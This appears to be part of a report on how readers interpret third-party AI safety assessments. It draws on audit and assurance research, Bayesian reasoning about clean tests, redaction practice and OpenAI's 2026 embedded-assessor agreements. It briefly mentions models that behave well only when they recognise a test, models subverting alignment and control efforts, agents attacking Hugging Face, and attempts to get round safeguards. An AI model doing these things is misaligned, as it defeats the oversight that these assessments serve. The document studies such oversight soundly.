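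Investors who read the auditor's paragraph were more likely to change their investment decision than those in either of the other groups. The footnotes contained the same information, so readers must have given it more weight because it came from the auditor. This supports having an outside assessor describe a model's known weaknesses even when the developer's system card already mentions them.

Christensen and his co-authors also found that the paragraph had less effect when a following paragraph offered a resolution of the matter. AI assessors often report a problem, such as a model that cheats on its tests, and then explain why it doesn't change their conclusion. Readers are right to be reassured if the explanation is good. But because the finding is about whether a resolution was present, it doesn't show whether readers can distinguish a convincing one from an empty one.

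*The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty* (Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues, 2020) studied how critical audit matter paragraphs work as warnings. In its first study, MBA students, financial analysts and attorneys had less confidence in the part of the accounts that the auditor had flagged. When participants then learned of an error in that area, they held the auditor less responsible for it than they did without the warning. UT Austin's own account of the research, *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (2016), adds that confidence in the accounts as a whole did not change.

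Readers in this study seem to have responded to the detail by lowering their confidence only in the area with the problem, much as a standard-setter would hope. In an AI report, a warning that the cyberattack tests were inconclusive might likewise make readers doubt the cyberattack results but not the biology results.

The drop in blame gives assessors a self-interested reason to disclose problems. An assessor could flag every area as uncertain to protect itself from later criticism, while telling readers very little. In a second study, with students acting as mock jurors, Kachelmeier and colleagues found that warnings reduced blame when they concerned measurement uncertainty, but not when they concerned a categorical decision. In an AI assessment, how often an attacker can get past a filter is a question of measurement, while whether the company published its framework on time is a categorical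 one. Most of the important questions about a model's capabilities concern measurement, so AI assessors could often have this protection.

Other professional readers hardly reacted to these paragraphs. In *Bank Directors' Perceptions of Expanded Auditor's Reports*, Boolaky and Quick (2016) ran an experiment in which 105 directors of German banks judged the quality of a company's accounts and audit and decided whether to lend to it. Key audit matters, the international version of these paragraphs, had no significant effect on their judgments. However, a statement of the level of assurance improved the directors' opinion of the accounts, the audit and the report, and made them more likely to grant the loan.

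Further detail could weaken even that effect. When the report also gave the size of error that counted as material, the stated assurance level did less to raise the directors' confidence in the accounts and their willingness to lend. Boolaky and Quick advise standard-setters to test additions before requiring them, but they don't take this result as a reason to disclose more or less in general. In the emissions experiment, a short, authoritative statement also influenced readers, though the audience and the kind of report were different.

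#### Evidence from share prices

*Unintended Effects of Critical Audit Matters* (2024) describes a study by Klevak, Livnat, Pei and Suslava of how markets reacted to the first critical audit matters published by American auditors, from July 2019 to May 2020. Companies with more extensive disclosures had more volatile shares, more disagreement among analysts and lower returns. The researchers conclude that investors saw a longer disclosure, with more audit procedures, as a sign of a riskier business. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) covers the same period and examines whether investors were wrong to do so.

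If the length of a report swayed readers, it misled them by making the developer look more dangerous, whereas critics of AI test lists usually fear that long lists make developers look safer. A developer whose assessor wrote 80 pages could look more dangerous than a rival whose assessor wrote ten. This would give developers a reason to prefer assessors who write short reports, and would penalise developers who allowed a closer look.

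The market evidence is weaker than the experiments, because nobody assigned the disclosures at random. Companies with complicated accounts may get long disclosures and also be riskier. The period also included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when share prices moved sharply for other reasons. The American Accounting Association's *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, a summary of another study, reports that the critical audit matter paragraphs generally gave the market no new information. Managers had expanded their footnotes in advance, and investors reacted negatively only to matters they had not expected and did not react to the rest.

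Investors in large listed companies have many sources besides the audit report, such as quarterly results and analysts' calls. People reading about an unreleased AI model often have only what the developer and its assessor publish. Unexpected findings might therefore be more common in AI reports than in audit reports, and might influence readers more.

In these experiments, readers trusted an answer more when it came with extra reasoning and thought better of a review when it contained more words, but they became more cautious when an auditor pointed to a specific difficulty. The results don't support a general rule that longer descriptions inflate confidence, and none of the experiments used an AI safety report. A list of procedures could make readers more confident or more cautious, depending on whether it contains only clean results or also describes what went wrong. Clean results need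 particular care because even a reader who studies every entry can draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### What ten clean tests are worth

Suppose an assessor runs ten tests on each of 1,000 models, 200 of which have a serious flaw, so the prior chance of a flaw is 20 percent. Each test detects the flaw in a flawed model 30 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, so all 800 sound models pass all ten tests.

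The first test misses 140 of the 200 flawed models. If the tests are independent, the second misses 98 of those 140, and after ten tests only five or six flawed models still have all clean results. They make up about 0.7 percent of the roughly 806 models with ten clean results.

Suppose that all ten tests are in English, and that 70 percent of serious flaws appear only in other languages. Each test still catches 30 percent of flaws, but always the same ones. The first test finds 60 flawed models and the other nine find nothing new. That leaves 140 flawed models among the 940 with clean records, or about 15 percent.

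Both assessors could truthfully publish the same list of ten tests with ten clean results. A reader who assumes the tests are independent when they share a blind spot would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 21.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the prior chance of a flaw and *m* is the chance that a flawed model passes every test, then:

> Chance of a flaw after only clean results = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*)

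The two cases differ only in *m*. If *n* tests are independent and each catches a flaw with probability *d*, *m* is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *d* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, that is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.028. If the tests all catch the same flaws, *m* stays at 1 − *d*, or 0.7, however many tests the assessor adds.

Real tests will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose no test can detect a share *s* of flaws, and each test independently catches the remaining flaws at a rate *r*. Then *m* is *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows the chance that a flaw remains after different numbers of clean tests, with each test's overall detection rate held at 30 percent.

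| Clean tests | No shared blind spot | 10% of flaws invisible to every test | 40% invisible | 70% invisible (complete overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| 50 | Nearly zero | 2.4% | 9.1% | 14.9% |

When 40 percent of flaws are invisible to every test, running 50 tests instead of ten makes almost no difference to the remaining risk, although the longer list would look far more impressive. Even if only one flaw in ten is invisible, the risk after ten clean tests is four times what a reader who assumed the tests were independent would expect.

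Independence doesn't help much if the tests are weak. If ten independent tests each catch only 5 percent of flaws and none finds one, the chance of a flaw would fall from 20 percent to 13 percent.

AI tests can share blind spots. The assessor might use the same automated grader throughout, so that any type of harmful answer the grader doesn't recognise passes every time. The assessor might also give the model too little computing power in all the tests, or run them all on a version that customers don't use. The most troubling case is a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, because it could pass any number of tests it recognises and still misbehave in use. Apollo Research's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that assessors can't dismiss this possibility.

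The calculation shows that even a specialist can't tell a risk of 0.7 percent from one of 15 percent using only the names and results of the tests. It doesn't prove that readers make this mistake. To prevent it, a report has to disclose what each test could have caught, roughly how often it would have caught it, and what the tests had in common, including languages, graders, prompts, model versions, budgets and any sign that the model recognised the tests.

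An assessor could measure the overlap by making 20 copies of a model, planting a different flaw in each, and running all ten tests on every copy. Suppose each test catches six of the 20 flaws. If every test catches the same six, the ten tests together catch only six and are worth little more than one test. If the tests are independent, together they should catch about 19. The results would fit in a grid with 20 rows and ten columns.

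This method is limited too, because the assessor can plant only the flaws it thinks of, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. It also requires more access than most outside assessors get, because someone has to modify the model. But the grid would give readers evidence of how much the tests add to one another, and an assessor could publish it with code names for the flaws and without revealing any prompts.

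## How readers interpret assurance levels, labels and attestations

Readers can rely on an assurance level instead of judging the tests themselves only if they know what the level means, or can at least tell which of two levels is higher. Accounting researchers have mostly studied this with sustainability reports, in which companies publish figures on matters such as emissions and water use. Companies may pay an outside firm to check these figures, and they usually buy the lower level of assurance. *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies. Fewer than 10 percent of those that published sustainability reports had obtained reasonable assurance, the higher level.

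### Whether readers can tell the two levels apart

A limited-assurance report normally compares its level of assurance with the higher one, but a reasonable-assurance report normally makes no comparison with the lower one. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do contrasting statements improve users' understanding of different assurance levels conveyed in assurance reports?*, tested whether these comparisons help readers understand the assurance levels. Each participant read either a limited-assurance or a reasonable-assurance report, and only some versions compared the amount of evidence and the level of assurance with those of the other kind of report. They also measured how much each participant knew about assurance.

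When neither kind of report compared limited with reasonable assurance, readers couldn't tell the two levels apart. When only the limited-assurance report included the comparison, as the rules required, only better-informed readers could. When both kinds of report included it, better-informed and less-informed readers both drew a clearer distinction. The reasonable-assurance report needs the comparison too, because someone who reads only that report has nothing to compare it with. In everyday English, a "reasonable" result is a fair one, so readers can't tell from the label alone that this is the higher level.

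General readers did not distinguish between levels of assurance in Sheldon and Jenkins's (2020) experiment, *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*. Sheldon and Jenkins recruited Americans online who had bought shares in the past year but did not trade them for a living. Participants read a fictional drinks company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions, which were about 60 percent better or worse than the industry average. The report came with limited assurance, reasonable assurance or none. Of the 260 people who finished, 153 passed the researchers' checks.

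On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated the report's believability at 1.77 with either no assurance or limited assurance, and 1.80 with reasonable assurance. When the company had good news, limited assurance raised believability from 1.44 to 2.08. The score with reasonable assurance was 1.65, not significantly different from either. But these groups were small, with 25 people in the limited-assurance group and 18 in the reasonable-assurance group. An experiment of that size has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation.

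Sheldon and Jenkins also asked the people who had seen no assurance report how far anyone had verified the emissions figures. Nothing they had read mentioned verification, yet 62 of the 67 thought there had been some, and 52 thought there had been at least a moderate amount. The question may have suggested verification to some people, although they could answer "no verification". If readers already assume that someone has checked the figures, a reasonable-assurance report only confirms what they believed.

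*The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level on nonprofessional investors' judgments* (Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 436 American investors. The researchers varied the level of assurance on a company's sustainability information and whether the assurance report was separate from or combined with the one on its accounts. With separate reports, investors found the information more credible and made higher investment judgments under limited assurance than under reasonable assurance, the opposite of what standard-setters intend. With combined reports, the level made no difference.

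*The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments* (Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper by the same four researchers, has the same design and main finding. It is probably an earlier account of the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. It also reports that participants thought the limited-assurance report conveyed more assurance than the reasonable-assurance one, so they had misunderstood the levels and weren't just drawn to the investment for some other reason.

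*Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) reports an Egyptian experiment in which participants reacted more favourably to reasonable assurance than to limited assurance, the lower level, whether or not it came from an audit firm. The participants were master's and doctoral business students. They read explanations of the levels, then a limited-assurance report on a renewable energy company, then a reasonable-assurance report on the same company.

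However, the result describes only 48 of the 87 participants, because the researchers excluded the 39 who could not correctly identify the assurance level they were shown. Everyone also saw the limited-assurance report first, so reading a second favourable report could explain part of the improvement. For a public assurance report, the 39 exclusions may matter more than the main result, since some of its readers will also misidentify the level.

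### How far investors overestimate limited assurance

A reader can know which level of assurance is higher and still expect too much of the lower one. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for this expectation gap among 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors. Both groups read a fictional electronics company's account of its water use and an assurance report on it. In the limited-assurance version, the auditor stated that the work was substantially less in scope and that they were not expressing an opinion.

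Participants had to answer questions about the level correctly before continuing, and those who got one wrong received feedback and tried again. They then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the account was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The table shows the average of the three ratings.

| Readers | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
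| Investors | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

Under reasonable assurance, the investors and auditors were about equally confident. Under limited assurance, the investors' confidence fell by only about half as much as the auditors', which left a gap of 0.69 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. That gap is modest, but it may be larger among people who skim a report, because these investors had just shown that they knew which level of assurance they were looking at.

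The gap seems to come mainly from the ratings of accuracy. Under limited assurance, investors on average rated the account's accuracy about 0.9 points higher than auditors did, but its completeness only about 0.2 points higher. Investors seem to have shared the auditors' doubts about what the company had left out, but trusted the published figures more. The researchers did not test this contrast, so it may be due to chance.

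The auditors' scores are a benchmark for what auditors think limited assurance is worth. Bhaskar and colleagues do not treat them as the correct answers, and the auditors might be too pessimistic. The accounting firm KPMG gave the researchers a grant, and the finding that reasonable assurance closes the gap suits firms that want to sell more of it. The comparison itself is fair because both groups read the same documents.

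The investors' agreement under reasonable assurance doesn't prove that they understood it either, because two people can give a report the same score for different reasons. Boolaky and Quick cite earlier research in which auditors' statements about reasonable assurance did not improve readers' understanding of an audit. They suggest that stating the level as a number might communicate it better.

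Researchers have known about expectation gaps in financial auditing since the 1970s, and Bhaskar and colleagues cite recent evidence that the gaps are shrinking as investors learn more. Readers of AI assurance reports have had much less time to learn.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Readers | How they met the levels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and Boo | Better-informed and less-informed readers | One report each, with or without a comparison between levels | Both groups drew a clear distinction when both kinds of report compared the levels |
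| Sheldon and Jenkins | 153 general readers | One report or none, with a comparison only in the limited-assurance version | No difference between levels |
| Dilla and colleagues | 436 nonprofessional investors | Sustainability assurance in a separate or combined report | Limited assurance rated higher in separate reports, no difference in combined ones |
| *Investors' Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures* | 48 business students, after 39 exclusions | Explanations first, then both reports in turn | Reasonable assurance rated higher |
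| Bhaskar and colleagues | 117 MBA students and 110 auditors | One report each, with questions about the level | Reasonable assurance rated higher by both, but investors gave limited assurance too much credit by auditors' standards |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in expertise. Knowing about assurance helped Low and Boo's participants when only the weaker report contained the comparison. Professionals may treat a low level as a bad sign. In research by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues that Sheldon and Jenkins review, financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a lower level of assurance on its environmental disclosures than one with no assurance. By contrast, general readers given good news found the company more believable with the lower level of assurance than with none.

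But business training alone isn't enough for readers to distinguish assurance levels. *Too Good To Be True* (Baier, Göttsche and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hodge and colleagues (2009) tested 126 master's students and found no overall effect of the level. The MBA students in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment did distinguish the levels, perhaps because they had to understand them before continuing, a requirement few readers of a published report will face.

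Small changes in wording also affect how readers interpret assurance levels. Hasan and colleagues (2003) showed shareholders one high-assurance report and four versions of a moderate-assurance report. According to Sheldon and Jenkins's summary, shareholders noticed a difference in assurance for three of the four versions. Researchers who tested only the fourth would have concluded that readers can't tell the levels apart.

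A report's layout can also hide the assurance level. Janvrin and colleagues found that people had more trouble understanding an assurance report covering both the accounts and the sustainability information, which may be why the level made no difference in that study. An assessor who covered information security, biological misuse and company governance in a single AI safety report, with a different level for each, would risk the same problem.

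Finally, readers can rank two reports more easily than they can judge one alone. The Egyptian students saw both assurance levels. A hospital comparing two AI developers might also see both, but someone reading about a single new model usually sees only one report and needs it to explain how its assurance level compares with the other.

None of this explains why the investors in Dilla and colleagues' study preferred the weaker assurance. The researchers suspect that slight differences in wording misled the investors. Another possible cause is that the comparison makes the limited-assurance report more detailed, and readers may take the detail as a sign of care, much as people trusted longer explanations in the experiments on length. Testing this would require adding an equally long comparison to the reasonable-assurance report and seeing whether the preference disappeared.

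### What "nothing has come to our attention" conveys

The usual limited-assurance conclusion is hard to read because it contains two negatives: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the safeguards did not operate." This describes only what the assessor noticed. A reader who cancels the negatives gets "we believe that the safeguards operated", which is close to a reasonable-assurance opinion and stronger than what the assessor concluded. Unless the report describes the assessor's work, "nothing" also sounds more comprehensive than it is.

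Readers notice how the conclusion is worded. Sheldon and Jenkins cite earlier studies in which positively worded conclusions conveyed more assurance than negatively worded ones and made the underlying information seem more reliable. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues' emissions experiment also found that readers were more confident with positive wording. Negative wording therefore tends to make readers appropriately less confident, but they can't tell from it how much less confident to be, and the word "limited" is too vague to help much.

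AI assessors often write in the negative form without calling it limited assurance. "We found no evidence that the model can help with novel cyberattacks" is a typical example. A headline writer may shorten this to "model can't help with cyberattacks", and many readers will do the same in their heads. An assessor can make that harder by adding what the tests could have found:

> We would probably have noticed if the model gave working attack code in response to ordinary requests. We did not test it with specialised tools, so we would probably have missed working attack code that it gave only with them.

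The second sentence gives readers a specific reason to be cautious. It also takes the assessor little effort to write, since anyone who planned the tests should know what those tests could miss.

### Which claims the assurance covers

Suppose a system card makes claims about biology, cybersecurity, deception and child safety, and an outside assessor has checked only the biology claims. A reader who remembers that the card was "independently assessed" may place more trust in all of its claims.

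Readers of companies' sustainability reports already often struggle to tell which claims have been assured. Baier and colleagues cite an analysis of 61 assurance statements, 87 percent of which covered only selected topics or sections of the company's report. Companies can choose topics on which they do well. Only 13 percent of the statements used symbols to mark the information the assurer had checked. In most cases, readers had to find the scope in the assurance statement and match it to the claims themselves.

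Sheldon (2016), in *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances*, notes that accountants sometimes give reasonable assurance on some of a company's disclosures and limited assurance on others in the same report. Even a reader who knows which claims the accountant checked may not know how thoroughly each was checked.

Readers may extend their trust in checked information to unchecked information presented with it. Baier and colleagues describe an experiment by Hodge (2001) in which investors received an audited financial statement and an unaudited letter to shareholders. The investors wrongly thought that the auditor had checked the letter, and found it more credible than they should have. Hodge called this credibility inflation. Readers could similarly place too much trust in a developer's account of its safety culture if it appears next to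 an assessor's test results.

Baier and colleagues tested whether marking the checked parts of a report affects how credible readers find it, and the results were not what they had predicted. They gave 150 business students in Germany and Australia a fictional textile company's sustainability report, which covered four topics. An assurer had checked either the topics that mattered most to the company and the people it affected, or only less important ones. The report either marked the checked topics with green ticks or left readers to find them in the text of the assurance report. A control group saw no assurance. The students rated the report's credibility from 1 to 7.

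| How readers learned what was checked | Most important topics checked | Only less important topics checked |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the assurance report | 4.86 | 4.49 |
| Green ticks beside the topics | 4.24 | 4.65 |

The control group's average was 4.50, so overall, readers gave the company hardly any credit for having assurance. When the assurer had checked the important topics, the ticks significantly lowered credibility. Baier and colleagues think readers mistook the ticks for an attempt to mislead them.

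Ticks beside the less important topics didn't lower credibility. They should have if credibility fell because readers sensibly inferred from the ticks that nobody had checked the other topics. The result is also fragile, as it depends on the researchers' decision to exclude two people with weak English and five whose ratings were unusual. With these seven included, the pattern was in the same direction, but the combined effect of the ticks and the choice of topics was no longer significant.

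This evidence is a reason for AI developers to use words instead of a decorative symbol to mark what outsiders have checked, but it is too limited to justify leaving out the marking altogether. A developer could write "SecureBio tested this claim" beside a biology result and "No outside organisation has tested this claim" beside the next one. Readers can then see what outsiders have not tested without having to interpret a missing tick.

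### Seals and certificates

A website seal discloses even less than a short assurance report. Some experiments have found that seals make people feel better protected or trust the provider more, while others have found no significant effect, according to Lins, Becker and colleagues in *A Design Theory for Certification Presentations*. Lins and colleagues attribute the mixed results partly to users, who often don't know what a certificate covers or what a provider had to do to earn it.

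Lins and colleagues tried showing some of the information behind the seal. They chose cloud storage because customers can't examine a provider's security before they hand over their files. Businesses buying access to an AI model would have a similar difficulty. They organised the information using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument, which includes a claim, the evidence for it, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. They also designed the presentations to be easy to take in.

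The richer presentations made users feel better protected and trust the provider more than a bare seal did, provided that the information suited the way they processed it and made a good argument. For the imaginary developer whose safeguards block help with biological weapons, a similar presentation might read:

> Specialists made 4,000 attempts to get round the biology safeguards, and three succeeded. The specialists used methods available to a skilled attacker but did not test retrained copies of the model.

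A reader can take this in within seconds, and anyone who wants more can follow a link to the full report.

An important limit of this research is that Lins and colleagues studied how certificates can increase trust. Providers want that increase in return for the $2,500 to $75,000 a year that a certificate usually costs, but readers need their trust to rise when the evidence is strong and fall when it is weak. An experiment could test this by showing some people a seal above strong evidence and others the same seal above weak evidence. If trust rose equally in both groups, the extra information would mostly help the provider.

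Two members of the team have also studied how to make certificates influence people who can't or won't read the details, by adding cues such as an authority's name or signs that other people approve. A well-known assessor's logo on a system card might influence readers in the same way, whatever the assessor had done.

### "Independently assessed" in a system card

The participants in these experiments judged companies' environmental claims or cloud storage, and many were students or paid online volunteers. A hospital's technical staff might read an AI system card far more carefully than they did, and a journalist on a deadline less carefully. But most participants had an assurance report with a defined level, which gave them much more information than a reader gets from the words "independently assessed" or "externally tested" in a system card.

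Either phrase, like "third-party assessment", could cover anything from two months of testing with full access to the model to a two-day review of the developer's own results. The developer also writes the system card, so the phrase is the developer's description of the assessor's work. If readers struggle to distinguish two levels that accountants have carefully defined, they are unlikely to guess how much work the phrase describes.

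Assurance labels may add the most credibility to favourable claims. In Sheldon and Jenkins' study, participants who saw no assurance report found bad news more believable than good news (2.10 versus 1.44). Limited assurance made a significant difference to believability only when the news was good. If readers of system cards react similarly, they will believe a developer that admits a weakness even if no outside party has confirmed it, and the label "externally tested" will mainly add credibility to claims that the model is safe, which the developer has the most reason to exaggerate.

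Leaving the phrase out doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all the people who saw no assurance report assumed some verification anyway. A developer that has had no outside check on a claim would have to say so for readers to know. Where there has been a check, it could replace "externally tested" with a few plain sentences:

> An outside firm tested the biology safeguards in the version released on May 6. It spent three weeks on the work and gave no opinion on whether the model is safe to release. No outside organisation tested our claims about cybersecurity.

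Low and Boo's results suggest that developers that use a formal scale would need to explain it in every report, including the strongest ones. A label such as "AAL-1" is especially easy to misread because it is the lowest of the four proposed AI Assurance Levels, while Level I is the highest grade of trauma center in American hospitals. Writing "AAL-1, the lowest of four levels" would prevent that mistake, and "AAL-3, the second highest of four levels" would help readers who see only the stronger report.

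Developers and assessors could test such wording before publishing it by showing different versions of a system card to a few hundred likely readers. They could then ask which claims an outsider had checked, how thoroughly, and what the outsider had concluded. Unlike credibility ratings, the readers' answers could be marked right or wrong.

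## What is kept out of public reports, and how assessors disclose the gaps

An outside assessor who sees a developer's confidential material can't publish all of it, so the public report will have gaps. The assessor may or may not have seen the missing evidence. If a developer redacts the results of a biology test, the assessor has still taken them into account, so the conclusion is just as sound but harder to check. If the developer refused to allow the test, the conclusion itself is weaker. Readers can't tell which happened unless the assessor explains it.

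### Which reasons for withholding hold up

Hazardous content is the clearest case for keeping material out of a public report. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may include detailed questions about how to make one, along with the correct answers. The Canadian institute's AAIMES Network post would allow assessors to share such material only with vetted recipients with a legitimate need for it. Other readers should get an account of how the assessor built and validated the questions, and possibly some invented examples. There is rarely a reason to hide that the test took place, since knowing that an assessor asked 300 questions about nerve agents doesn't help anyone make one. Publishing the score is riskier, because a poisoner could use a very high score to choose a model. But the developer can strengthen its safeguards before the report comes out, so the assessor should delay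 publishing the score rather than withhold it permanently.

A full description of how an assessor got past a model's safeguards would help others do the same. The Canadian institute suggests sending these details securely to the developer or to government institutes, after carefully considering what outsiders could infer from the public version. Even a test's name can reveal too much. For example, an attacker could learn what to try from "Test 9, requests split across two languages". The assessor could instead call it "Test 9, attempts to get round the biology filter" and still report that 14 of 200 attempts succeeded.

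If the flaw hasn't been fixed, the assessor might reasonably leave out Test 9 altogether for a few weeks. OpenAI asked for such a pause in September 2026, when it published its principles for outside assessors. Developers would get time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The pause needs an end date, because otherwise a developer could keep a finding from the public by never fixing the flaw.

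A test can also lose its value once it is public. Developers train models on text from the internet, so later models may have been trained on the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Suppose an assessor publishes 100 of its 500 questions, and a year later a new model answers 90 percent of the published questions correctly but only 65 percent of the hidden ones. If the two sets are equally difficult, the model was probably trained on the published questions, and 65 percent is the better measure of its ability. The Canadian institute recommends holding questions back for this purpose, and notes that assessors still disagree about how many. Holding back only a few won't help much, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar questions for training. But the risk of contamination does not justify hiding the test's name, size or score.

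Tests of a model's behaviour need a little more secrecy. If an assessor publishes the details of an invented situation that tempts a model to deceive someone, later models may recognise it. The assessor can still report that the model was deceptive in two of six such situations.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason, because keeping them mainly protects the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives computing power and training as examples of topics the company considers commercially sensitive. A developer can fairly ask an assessor to remove details of how it trained a model, since a rival could copy them, but the assessor can usually report what the model did without those details. It is harder to decide whether to withhold results for unreleased models, because they might reveal what the company will sell next year. That could justify waiting until release,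 but some models are never released, and the company's staff may still rely on them for important work.

Embarrassment doesn't justify hiding a test or its result. An opinion piece in the Financial Express distinguishes between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment, but the two are hard to separate. A developer is unlikely to give embarrassment as its reason, and most embarrassing findings contain some confidential detail that it can cite instead. One check is to ask whether the developer would have withheld the same detail if the result had been good. For example, if a company's last system card reported that its model refused 99 percent of dangerous biology requests, the company would have little basis for calling this year's figure of 80 percent a trade secret.

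### Different versions for different readers

Assessors can share details with some readers that they withhold from the public. The Canadian institute sorts readers into the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent oversight organisations, and the developer. Its scheme resembles the Frontier Model Forum's three groups for biology, but the institute says explicitly that the developer may need the most detail, because the developer has to fix the flaws. For Test 9, the public might learn how many attempts succeeded, a government institute might also learn the method, and the developer would get every prompt and reply.

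The developer has the fullest version of the report, but also the most reason to keep quiet about it. Someone outside the company's management should therefore hold the same version and be able to compare it with the public one, which can be less detailed but shouldn't be more favourable. If the assessor numbers the tests identically in both, this reader can quickly see whether any test is missing from the public version. The reader can also check that the two conclusions match.

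### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, after details emerged of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On November 16, OpenAI named the first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord.

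Each assessor has a different task and different terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and employees | Two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detection |
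| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of what it did, and monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | A report on released models only, with redactions |
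| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, after redaction |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of terms. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Neither Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) nor Mother Jones reports payment terms for the other three.

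OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI has the same power over the research teams "in many cases". Any company would screen people before giving them access to its most sensitive systems, but a developer could also use this power to keep out a demanding critic. Readers would find out only if the assessor disclosed the rejection.

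METR has a narrow subject, but it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments for the training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to the newsletter thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, but have not agreed on its scope.

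Goodfire's work is the least like third-party assurance. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. The Frontier Model Forum would call this supplementation, and thezvi compares it to contract work. Readers of Goodfire's findings would also want to know that, according to a report by The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

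#### Results that only the board will see

Transluce's access includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce isn't allowed to publish any results about such models. The public therefore knows that the assessment covers an internal model, but won't learn the results.

This could leave out the most important finding. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise during internal use, often long before release. Suppose OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception in its released models but miss it in the internal one. Transluce could truthfully publish a favourable account of how the tests perform on the released models, and the public would not learn of the failure.

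Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent. The committee can compare the public version with the full one, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it directly. This is a real check on OpenAI's managers, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. An insurer or a government department would have to trust that the committee acts on what it reads.

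Transluce can also request more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

### What a developer's attestation is worth

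Conversations with staff are among the main benefits of working inside a company, but they are hard to use in a public report. An engineer might be mistaken or speaking in confidence. Under its agreement, Apollo can publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells an assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks in June. The assessor could look for the gap in the system's logs. If it finds one, it no longer needs the engineer's word and can report the outage as its own finding, subject to redaction. If it can't get the logs, it can ask the company for a statement such as this:

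> The developer attests that the monitor did not operate between June 3 and June 17.

The attestation is still a claim by the developer, and the report should present it as one. But it is better evidence than the engineer's remark, because the company has had a chance to check it and has committed to specific dates. If the dates are wrong, someone who later finds the logs can prove it. A false attestation could also have legal consequences in a state such as Illinois, whose law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

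An attestation's credibility depends partly on whom it helps. A company has little reason to invent a failure of its own monitor. But if it attests that the monitor ran all year without interruption, readers learn little more than they would from a system card. Financial auditors also ask managers for signed statements, but can't base an opinion on those alone.

If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A company could refuse because there is a problem, but also because the employee was wrong, because the answer would reveal a trade secret, or because its lawyers are reluctant to sign any attestation. How strongly a refusal suggests a problem depends on how much more often the company refuses when there is one than when there isn't.

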